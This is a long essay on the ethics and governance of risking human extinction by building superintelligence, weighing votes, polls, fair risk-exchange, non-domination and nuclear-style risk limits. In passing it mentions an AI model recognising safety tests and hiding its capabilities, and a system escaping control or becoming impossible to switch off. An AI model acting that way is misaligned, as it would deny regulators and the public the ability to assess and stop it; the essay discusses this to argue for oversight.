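In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up their country's first nuclear power station, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the reactor never started. If roughly 15,000 voters had switched from no to yes, it would have started, and nearly half the voters would have had to live with a risk they had rejected.

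**Collective authorisation** is permission that a vote or a legitimate public body gives for a whole population, including the people who object. It is weaker than actual consent because the losing side has not agreed, and Hansson would not call it informed consent. But it gives nobody a veto, so a developer who could never get the consent of all eight billion people might still hope to win a vote.

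### How large a majority, and of whom?

Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't say how large that majority must be. Suppose it is 60%. If the roughly two billion people under 15 count as part of the population but can't vote, 4.8 billion people would have to say yes, which is 80% of everyone older. If only people aged 15 or over count, 3.6 billion votes would be enough, which is fewer than half of the people at risk.

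Nobody has ever held a worldwide vote, so Häggström's standard would stop development for years, much as a unanimity rule would. But a company could eventually win a majority by making its systems safer or arguing its case better.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

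Under the statement, a majority could not lift the ban by itself. If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, little extinction risk would remain for the public to accept. Voters therefore could not approve the 2% project under the statement unless scientists considered it safe despite its 2% chance of killing everyone. Häggström's majority could in principle approve a risk that scientists still considered serious, although he also wants developers to show that the risk is small.

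The condition about public support doesn't specify which public has to agree, how strongly, or whether a poll would be enough. The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The text that accompanied the statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A machine could meet the first definition and still be worse than people at many things, so a voter might accept one kind of system and refuse the other.

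### What people tell pollsters

The institute published its own poll around the same time, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Two American polls covered related questions the following summer. One is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and Jain (2026) describes the other in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

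| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
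| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | A ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Jain | 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% say it is likely |

Voters' support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. In the same survey, 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, a margin of more than three to one, but only 21% preferred a ban to safety standards, which won by about the same margin. A campaigner for a ban and a company opposed to one could therefore both quote the survey accurately.

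Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting from 100% the 5% who want it as quickly as possible, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent. The 64% combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want the technology, and only the first group could become part of a majority in favour. For expert-level AI, a less powerful technology, the institute reports the two groups separately, at 40% and 17%.

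The institute surveyed 2,000 people in one country, though its co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, said it had asked humanity whether it approved of these systems and complained that nobody developing them had done so. The AI Policy Institute drew its sample from online panels that people choose to join, and both organisations want stricter rules. Views were more mixed in an October 2025 university survey of 2,519 American adults, who saw both risks and benefits in AI (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). But that survey was about AI in general, and people who like using a chatbot may still not want anyone to build a superintelligence.

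Bostrom's calculations imply that, other things being equal, older people should want an earlier launch. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. The institute did not mention longer lives in its question, and people of Ana's age may doubt that AI will cure anything in time for them. Still, a developer can't infer from Bostrom's calculations that older people support an earlier launch.

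These results show whether people want superintelligence and on what conditions, but not what chance of extinction they would accept in return for higher incomes or longer lives. They therefore don't confirm Häggström's guess that ordinary people would ridicule such a gamble. The 82% who want companies to demonstrate control might disagree among themselves about whether a system with a 2% chance of escaping was under control.

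### What a vote adds to a poll

In a poll, people respond to a subject that somebody else has raised. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't name it. These voters probably choose a candidate for other reasons, so the candidate's victory is weak evidence of whether they accept the risk. This is why Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue.

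A campaign would also give people time to learn what they are deciding. Opponents could challenge a company's safety claims in public, and voters would face a definite proposal instead of a pollster's summary. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that choosing which risks to take must be democratic, with deliberation as well as voting. They suggest citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and argue about it before recommending a policy. A wider group of citizens would then have to approve the policy, because they would bear the risk.

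Deliberation might not help the companies. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act after studying a danger closely, as members of assemblies on climate change did. They also mention the common complaint that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A developer could make the same complaint about AI, but would then have to explain why their own tolerance for risk should decide the matter.

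Cremer and Kemp also claim that large and diverse groups tend to make more accurate judgments than a few experts. They rely partly on a mathematical model by Hong and Page and partly on the record of democracies, which prevent famines and fight fewer wars. But famines and wars recur, so governments and voters could learn from earlier mistakes, which they can't do with extinction. A better reason to ask the public is that the decision isn't purely technical. Engineers may know best how likely a system is to escape, but they have no special skill in weighing Ana's hope of a cure against Ben's next sixty years.

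Unlike a poll such as the institute's survey, an election also lets people dismiss those responsible if things go badly. Voters can change their minds, too. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and in 2010 their parliament allowed new reactors to replace old ones.

### May a majority stake a minority's lives?

Suppose a chemist has a gas that could cure every patient in a hospital but has a 2% chance of killing the whole town, so she needs the town's permission to release it. If the town votes, 60% say yes and she releases the gas, the other 40% face the same danger as if she had released it without asking.

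The people in the majority are also risking their own lives, which makes the vote fairer than one in which healthy people decide to test a drug on prisoners. But voters may have very different amounts to gain. Those with a sick relative in the hospital accept the danger for someone they love, while a young family with nobody there faces the danger without any benefit. In a worldwide vote, people like Ana could similarly outvote people like Ben.

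Critics of solar geoengineering raised a similar objection, arguing that the technology was incompatible with democracy because nobody could opt out of it. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, reply that no government works by letting people opt out. A factory owner who dislikes a pollution law must still obey it, and democracies tax, conscript and expropriate people who object. They quote Rousseau's view that only the original agreement to form a state requires everyone's consent, and that people afterwards consent to its laws by living there. Hume's example of the man carried aboard a ship is also an objection to the claim that living in a state amounts to consent.

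Conscription is the best of these examples for a defender of AI development, because it puts dissenters' lives at risk. Roughly 5% of the people who served in Britain's armed forces during the Second World War died, which is a greater risk than 2%. Few people think Parliament had no right to conscript men who had voted against the government.

But Parliament acted because the country was already in danger, like the space agency that tries to deflect an asteroid. It did not conscript children, and it let conscientious objectors apply to avoid fighting. If it had conscripted men for a war meant only to double everyone's income, a large majority in favour would not have made the war acceptable. Horton and colleagues themselves accept that fundamental rights limit what a democracy may do. They only doubt that solar geoengineering would violate those rights more seriously than taxes and conscription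 already do.

Wartime law therefore refutes the claim that a majority may never risk the lives of people who object. It also suggests that the majority needs a purpose about as serious as national defence. Curing most fatal diseases might be such a purpose.

Nuclear power is a weaker precedent for AI developers. A government can license a reactor despite its neighbours' protests, but regulators hold the risk to each neighbour far below 2%, and a family that is still worried can move. A nuclear accident also leaves survivors who can shut down other reactors, as Germany began to do after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

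Nuclear weapons are an uncertain precedent for authorising such a risk. Governments have imposed the danger on the world for decades, including on people who object, but it is much less clear that their citizens ever authorised it. Cremer and Kemp treat nuclear weapons as a warning. The United States gave its president sole power to order a launch and surrounded its arsenal with secrecy, which weakened public control over the most dangerous decision the government could make.

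### Whose votes would count?

The Czech nuclear power station at Temelín is about 50 kilometres from Austria. Many Austrians have opposed it for decades, but they can't vote in Czech elections. An extinction risk puts everyone on Earth in the Austrians' position, except the citizens of the country that makes the decision. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's people. Donald Trump won its 2024 presidential election with about 77 million votes, fewer than one for every hundred people alive.

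Many political theorists hold that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have some say in it. The Oxford Principles, rules that British scholars proposed for geoengineering, apply this idea to research that could change the climate. Under these rules, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and, ideally, obtain their prior informed consent. But Wong (2015), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, points out that asking everyone would be practically impossible and that expecting everyone to agree is implausible.

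Wong argues that the kind of consent people demand depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. People who think citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while those who favour representative government may be satisfied with a decision by legitimate representatives, on the ground that citizens have accepted, or would accept, the institution those representatives serve in. Wong takes neither side. One approach he describes is to choose a form of consent that suits both the technology and the political beliefs of the people affected. For AI, that might mean a referendum in Switzerland and a parliamentary vote in India. This approach is harder to apply in a country whose people have never been free to say how they want to be governed.

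He also distinguishes whether a decision is legitimate from whether imposing a risk on a particular person is morally justified, and concentrates on legitimacy. If a properly elected world assembly approved the 2% project, Ben might have to admit that the assembly was entitled to make the decision, but he could still say that it had given him no good reason for putting his life at risk.

No such assembly exists, but Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer (2013), in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, describe a body that could do a similar job. They had earlier compared large geoengineering experiments with medical trials, which require each participant's consent. But nobody can take part in a climate experiment unless everybody does, so they replace universal consent with approval by a legitimate global institution. They adapt a test that the political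 theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane devised for such bodies:

- Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
- The larger undemocratic states should probably consent as well, because so many people live in them. Morrow and colleagues add this condition themselves.
- The institution must not persistently violate human rights, must keep to its stated mission, and must do more good than any feasible alternative.
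- It must be transparent, and outsiders must be able to challenge it and impose penalties when it fails.

Morrow and colleagues take the last condition especially seriously. They would deny that a body of well-meaning experts was legitimate unless the global public could monitor and sanction it, even if the UN General Assembly had voted unanimously to create it. AI companies, which mostly test their own systems in private, are much further from meeting this condition than such a body would be.

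Morrow and colleagues claim only that their institution could approve experiments. Deploying the technology might require stricter conditions, such as a larger role for the General Assembly. This distinction makes sense for geoengineering, because researchers could stop spraying and most of the particles would fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. Developers of a superintelligent system might not be able to stop, since the system could escape during testing. They would therefore need the stricter approval before the experiment began.

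Representation also wouldn't settle the argument about rights. An institution fails the test if it violates human rights, and Ben's complaint is that the 2% project violates his, so the institution can't answer him just by pointing to the vote.

Building such a body would take years, and a government might prefer to act alone. Horton and colleagues, who are otherwise relaxed about the politics of geoengineering, see this as a real threat to democracy. They think a state that used the technology against the wishes of the international community could deny other people a meaningful say in something that greatly affects them. An American or Chinese government that approved the 2% project on its own would do the same, however large its majority at home.

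### A decision that nobody could reverse

People who lose an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Horton and colleagues cite, thinks democracies are stable because no party is permanently out of power and no policy is permanently ruled out. If the 2% project fails, the losing side will not be able to reverse the decision at a later election, because everyone will be dead.

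Democracies make other decisions that they can't undo, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir or going to war. But after those decisions, there are usually survivors who can vote out the leaders who were wrong and avoid repeating the mistake. Success with superintelligence might be irreversible too, because a public that came to dislike living alongside such a system might no longer be able to vote to switch it off.

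A legislature could keep more control by approving one step at a time. It might authorise a single training run, set an expiry date for the permission and require new evidence before the next vote. This would work well if the danger grew slowly and with clear warning signs, but it would not help if the system became uncontrollable during a run already approved.

Refusing permission is easier to reverse than granting it, because next year's legislature can lift a ban. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, and the same reasoning would support a higher threshold for launching superintelligence than for delaying it. But lifting the ban can't reverse the delay for someone who died of heart disease while it was in force.

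### What governments have approved so far

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported the same month.

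A defender of the companies could argue that the accord authorised the risk, because an elected president who knew that experts feared extinction met the people building the technology and let them continue. This argument has some force for Americans, since they chose him to make decisions of this kind. But AI risk played little part in the 2024 election, Congress did not vote on the accord, and he had no authority to accept the danger for the other 96% of the world's population. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment gives the public somebody to hold responsible, but the public still has not voted on the risk.

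Elected legislatures have passed binding AI laws, but these laws don't address whether anyone may risk human extinction. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In 2024, the European Parliament and the EU's national governments approved the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2026, the EU postponed the act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

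Lawmakers who regulate an activity usually mean to allow it. A parliament that requires seat belts, for example, has decided that people may drive. Similarly, these laws probably authorise companies to build models like today's. But they are hard to read as permission to build a superintelligent system that might kill everyone, because few of the legislators who voted for them thought they were deciding whether to allow one.

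The companies have begun to ask for outside limits. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had promised to match that commitment and that Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

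NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that people from AI companies, including some who had recently left, gave evidence on AI risk to the New York City Council on 5 October.

Slower development could reduce the danger and would give voters more time to consider it. But if executives choose the pace, they can also choose to speed up again. Evaluators could help the public judge a company's claims, provided they can publish their findings. Amodei's proposals would come closer to collective authorisation if a public body could use those findings to force a company to stop a project.

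No such body exists internationally. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to the Associated Press, but a briefing is not a request for permission. Two days later the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence, and the next exchange is due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Even if the two governments agreed on a limit and all their citizens supported it, they would represent only a little over a fifth of the people at risk.

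## Could a fair exchange of risks replace consent?

Motorists may endanger pedestrians although no pedestrian has explicitly agreed to this and hardly any country has voted on whether to allow cars. Hansson, who thinks requiring consent would give everyone an unworkable veto, explains this without relying on consent. In 2003 he proposed that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, who may override that right only if the risk is part of an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that benefits her. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists his criterion among nine standards of acceptable risk.

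### How Hansson builds his criterion

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, repairs a simple rule that permits a risk whenever the total benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them. The rule might permit a polluting factory because it enriches all of Sweden, even though its neighbours bear all the health risk and get a small part of the money. In the conference talk *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he pointed out that economists are much stricter about money. Under the Pareto standard, nobody may take a rich man's money to help a poor woman unless he agrees, yet standard risk analysis lets him endanger her against her will if he gains enough.

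Suppose the rule instead permits a risk only when the person in danger gets the greater benefit. A woman gains nothing when a stranger drives past her, nor does he when she drives past him, so each could forbid the other's trip. Hansson therefore looks at the practice as a whole. If everyone may drive, each person accepts some danger from the others and gets the use of the roads in return.

People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, a factory might pollute a man's neighbourhood to make a product he never buys, while a distant factory endangers other people to make something he uses. If one of those people buys what the man's local factory makes, the two have in effect traded risks. Hansson would allow any such system that benefits each person in it.

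He adds the word "equitable" to rule out a society with two classes, in which the upper class lives safely while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains, but the lower class can complain that it bears the danger and gets almost none of the benefit.

Road traffic mostly passes the fair-exchange test. At current rates, an average person has about a 1% chance of dying on the roads over a lifetime. In return she can travel to work, and even if she never drives, lorries bring her food and an ambulance can reach her, so the exchange is plausibly good for her. The system is less clearly equitable, since about nine in ten road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, but safer roads there would be a better remedy than a ban on cars. In Hansson's view, drivers also keep some duties to the people they endanger,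 because a fair system overrides the right not to be exposed to risk without cancelling it.

### Does an AI project belong to such a system?

Hansson and his colleague Hélène Hermansson turned this approach into a set of questions about who faces a risk, who benefits and what role each party plays. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* applies these questions to nuclear power. In the 2% project, eight billion people face the danger, but a few executives decide whether to go ahead, and the profits go first to their shareholders.

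The people in danger also impose very little risk in return. A farmer who has never used a computer may give her cattle antibiotics, which helps resistant bacteria spread and slightly endangers an engineer at OpenAI. Hansson would let us count that risk, but it is far smaller than a 2% chance of killing the engineer. A 2% risk of death is about twice an average person's lifetime risk of dying in traffic, but faced all at once.

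A defender could answer that AI is part of a much larger system. Modern technology has brought the farmer vaccines and fertiliser, and it might work to her advantage even after subtracting a 2% risk from AI. But a drunk driver could make the same argument, since road traffic benefits most people even with a few drunk drivers on the road. To rule out the drunk driver's argument, Hansson needs a further requirement, for example that the particular risk make the system more advantageous to the people exposed to it. He calls his criterion preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail.

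*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, treats the criterion as preferable to simply maximising expected utility. The criterion is hard to meet when risks cross borders. If such an experiment leads to a vaccine that the farmer's country can't afford, she has shared the risk of an outbreak and gained nothing. An AI company that sold its cures only to rich countries would treat her the same way.

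The 2% project works to a person's advantage only if her break-even risk is above 2%. On Jones's figures, someone who spends $40,000 a year should accept a 2% risk of death to double her income, but Elena, who values her life far more highly, should not. Hansson requires an advantage for each person, so Elena's loss rules out the project however much Farid gains. This test is nearly as strict as requiring everyone's consent, except that nobody can block the project out of spite or to extract a payment.

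A single gamble is also harder to call an advantage than a practice with many separate risks. Hansson accepts weighing outcomes by their probability for policies such as a seat-belt law, which might reduce a region's road deaths from about 400 a year to 300. He thinks this method can't be defended in the same way for a nuclear war or a major threat to human life, because there aren't many cases over which good and bad luck could even out.

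### How would the gains have to be shared?

Sharing the gain equally could leave richer people worse off, even if it looks equitable because everyone faces the same 2% risk. Suppose the average income worldwide is $14,000 a year and the project doubles the total, so that each person gets an extra $14,000 a year. That transforms the life of someone on $1,000 a year, but it adds only 7% to an income of $200,000. By Jones's formula with log utility, the richer person would need a gain of about $33,600 a year to accept the risk. Equal sharing would worsen the prospects of anyone on more than about $93,000 a year, so the project would fail the test of working to everyone's advantage.

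The company could instead pay each person the minimum that would make the gamble worthwhile to them and give the remaining gains to the poorest. On these assumptions, the gains would easily cover the minimum payments. But the richest people would be entitled to the largest of these payments for taking the same risk as everyone else, which many would find inequitable. Hansson leaves open how to measure a fair share.

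*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit, before anyone knows which of them will make a fortune, to giving away part of any extreme profits. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

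The promise is cheap if a company makes it early. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American company law would therefore allow the promise, just as it lets a young company grant share options that end up worth billions. A company on the verge of a windfall would find the promise much harder to justify to its shareholders.

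The clause has an advantage over most taxes because the money could go to people in other countries. An American tax on AI profits would probably benefit mainly Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues also recognize that it would be unfair for a few owners to become immensely rich when "humanity at large will have borne the risk".

But the payments are small compared with the danger. Divided equally among eight billion people, $488 billion is $61 each, while someone on $40,000 a year would need more than $5,000 extra every year to accept a 2% risk. The farmer might not even get $61, since the people distributing the money could spend it on retraining workers who had lost their jobs. World output is now well over $100 trillion, so a company would owe nothing unless its profit exceeded $100 billion a year.

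The payment also depends on a company's profit, not on the danger it creates. A careful company with huge profits would owe a great deal, even if a reckless one owed nothing because it had gone bankrupt after gambling with everyone's life. A company should always gain by earning more, so the clause gives it no new reason to slow down. If the gamble fails, there are no profits to share and nobody to receive them. O'Keefe and colleagues don't present the clause as a complete solution. They also worry that companies would find loopholes or break their promises, and they accept that taxation might be better overall.

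*Democratising AI* (2023) gives a different reason to share profits, which is that generative AI gets much of its value from centuries of human work in its training data. If so, companies would owe people money even if AI were perfectly safe, and paying that debt would not give them permission to endanger anyone.

### A risk that someone can impose at will

A generous company could still have too much power over the people it endangers. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) discusses residents of Chandler, Arizona, who attacked self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets in 2018. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test. Companies had moved such tests from California to Arizona, which had looser rules, and residents had no formal say in the decision.

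Maheshwari and Nyholm explain the complaint using republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Republicans think a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if he never uses it. They call this **domination**. An enslaved man with a kind master may do as he likes today, but the master could change his mind tomorrow. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Maheshwari and Nyholm say that one party dominates another if it can interfere at will and with impunity, meaning without serious penalty or having to justify itself.

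Someone who imposes a risk on people can dominate them even if the risk is small and never harms them, because they still depend on somebody who could increase it. Money doesn't remove the problem, since a company has the same power after it has paid. Reciprocity doesn't remove it either, because two drunk drivers who endanger each other also dominate each other. Even careful drivers depend somewhat on one another's goodwill. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this dependence is an objection to driving, but that the benefits of driving can outweigh it.

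AI development fits their description well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway, as Häggström recounts. The judgement may have been sound, but the company made it for everybody. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework now sets danger levels that determine whether it may release a model. But OpenAI imposed these rules on itself and can rewrite them, much as a kind master can go back on his own resolutions.

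Executives who caused extinction would die too, but they can still be said to act with impunity because nobody else would control that penalty. A check on them therefore has to work before the disaster.

### Which checks would be enough?

Maheshwari and Nyholm want people at risk to take part in the decision, challenge it, propose alternatives and hold the decision-makers to account, but they leave the details open. For AI, someone outside the company would at least need the power to inspect its work, block a training run and punish violations while the project was under way. Votes could be one check on whoever held that power. The checks would also have to apply across borders, or a company could move to a country with looser rules, as the car companies moved to Arizona.

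A regulator also needs good information. Häggström warns that an AI model may recognise a safety test and hide what it can do. A regulator who relied on such tests would have the legal power to stop a project but would not know when to use it.

A developer that faced all these checks could still impose a 2% risk. Suppose an international regulator with these powers, answerable to the public everywhere, approves the 2% project after years of open argument. The company no longer acts at will or with impunity, so Ben can't complain that it dominates him, but he can still complain that he may die at twenty. Maheshwari and Nyholm could agree with him, because they think domination is only one of the things that can make imposing a risk wrong. They also concede that domination doesn't easily explain what is wrong with endangering babies, since Pettit's account is about relations between adults.

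The test raises a further difficulty even if the project succeeds. Suppose the superintelligent system treats everyone well, but nobody could stop it if it ceased to do so. People would be in much the same position as the man with the kind master. They would depend on the system even if, as some republicans might argue, a machine cannot dominate anyone.

### High risk with oversight, low risk without it

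An international project might have a 20% chance of killing everyone but divide its gains equally and let an independent, publicly accountable regulator stop the work at any time. It would pass the non-domination test. But if success would only double an average American's income, the project would fail Hansson's criterion, because her break-even risk for that gain is about 10%, even with log utility.

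If success would also let people live for another 1,400 years, Hansson's criterion helps much less. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, the gamble is good for everybody compared with never building the system. Compared with waiting for safety work to reduce the risk by a tenth each year, it is still good for Ana but not for Ben, who would do better to wait about four years. Hansson doesn't specify which comparison to use, and many people would think a one-in-five chance of killing everyone was too high under either one.

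Suppose a secretive company that answers to nobody runs a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, or eight expected deaths, and gives its life-saving medicines to the whole world. Hansson's criterion seems to permit this, since everyone shares the danger and everyone benefits. But the company could decide to take a 10% risk next year, and nobody could stop it. The non-domination test identifies this problem, which is easy to miss when considering only the present risk. Refusing the medicines would still be a mistake. A government would do better to supervise the company and let the work continue.

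Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest adding a ban on domination to Hansson's criterion. Hansson's own 2013 book, *The Ethics of Risk*, has a section on "Justice and equal influence". The secretive company's power would be objectionable under a combined standard, but that standard still would not settle whether the 20% project could go ahead.

Someone unsure which standard is right could score the project under each and average the scores, giving more weight to the standard they trust more. Van de Poel objects that moral theories share no common scale, and that such a calculation doesn't give the people at risk a reason they could assess. For example, being told that his complaint had received a weight of 0.4 would hardly satisfy Ben. Van de Poel prefers that decision-makers deliberate, revising their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

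Another standard on his list would rule out the 20% project. It makes a risk acceptable only to the extent that people could reverse, repair or compensate for the harm. But, like a rule against all irreversible harms, it would also forbid driving unless it had an exception for small enough risks.

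## Could a numerical risk limit replace consent?

In Britain, a regulator sets the maximum risk of death that a nuclear power station may impose on people living nearby. The operator must stay below that limit but does not need each resident's consent. A government could regulate AI the same way, allowing any project whose chance of killing everyone is below a set limit. Developers would then not need consent from eight billion people, and voters would not have to judge every project.

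### How regulators choose a limit

In 1986, after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in 1988. Its revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), explains that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust somebody to control it, but still want it reduced.

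HSE gives four levels for one person's yearly risk of death:

- **1 in 1,000** is the most that any large group of workers should face.
- **1 in 10,000** is the most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant.
- **1 in 100,000** is the benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station.
- **1 in 1 million** is broadly acceptable, so HSE would not ask for costly improvements below it.

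HSE based these figures largely on risks people already live with. Large groups of workers, such as coalface miners, ordinarily accepted a risk of at most about 1 in 1,000. The public limit is ten times stricter because workers know the danger and have some choice about it, while people living nearby have no choice. The public limit was also close to the average Briton's yearly risk of dying in traffic.

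An operator whose plant meets the limit must still make it safer if it reasonably can. According to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the operator may reject a safety measure only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but it starts from a factor of ten for high risks. Suppose a backup pump costs £5 million and would prevent harm worth £1 million. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to buy it.

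Regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets the highest tolerable yearly risk that accidents will kill a particular person at 1 in 10,000. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the highest tolerable yearly risk from the whole site is 1 in 100,000, and inspectors press for improvements until the risk is below 1 in 10 million.

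### The same limits at extinction scale

A limit on each person's risk works partly because few people live near a power station. If a thousand neighbours each face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the station will kill one of them every ten years on average. If an AI system posed the same yearly risk of extinction, it would pass HSE's test for each individual but cause 800,000 expected deaths a year. The chance of extinction within a century would be about 1%. Even a risk of 1 in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, the figure that troubled Häggström, and HSE's levels would allow that risk every year.

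ONR's limit for large accidents does not solve the problem, because it puts an accident that kills 100 people in the same category as one that kills eight billion. One could extend the limit by holding expected deaths constant. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 of killing 100 people is one expected death every thousand years. To match that, the yearly risk of killing everyone could be no higher than about 1 in 8 trillion. ONR has not proposed such a figure, and no engineer could show that a system as complicated as an advanced AI meets it.

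The 2% project is 200 times over HSE's limit for a member of the public, even if we ignore everyone else's deaths. HSE's limits are annual and the project would impose its risk only once, so its defenders could average the 2% over 200 years, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year. But ONR tells inspectors not to accept a case that relies solely on averaging a risk over a longer period. That is sensible, because people near a dangerous plant face the danger now.

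The duty to reduce risk would be very demanding for AI. A measure that removed one percentage point of extinction risk would prevent 80 million expected deaths, so hardly any cost to a company would be grossly disproportionate. If the measure delayed AI, a regulator would also have to count the people who would die waiting for cures, as Bostrom would insist.

### The atomic bomb and the particle collider

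Scientists have twice had to decide what chance of destroying the world was small enough to accept. During the Manhattan Project, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the fire should go out. Their report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, and gives no probability of disaster. As Häggström notes, they ended it by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

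In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible.

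If Buck was right, Compton was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The project was secret, so almost nobody outside it could question his limit or the calculations, however tolerable that number might seem during a war that had killed tens of millions.

The second case concerned a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Around 1999, some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter on Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered with theoretical arguments and evidence from space, where similar collisions happen naturally. One group used the evidence from space to put the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 50 million.

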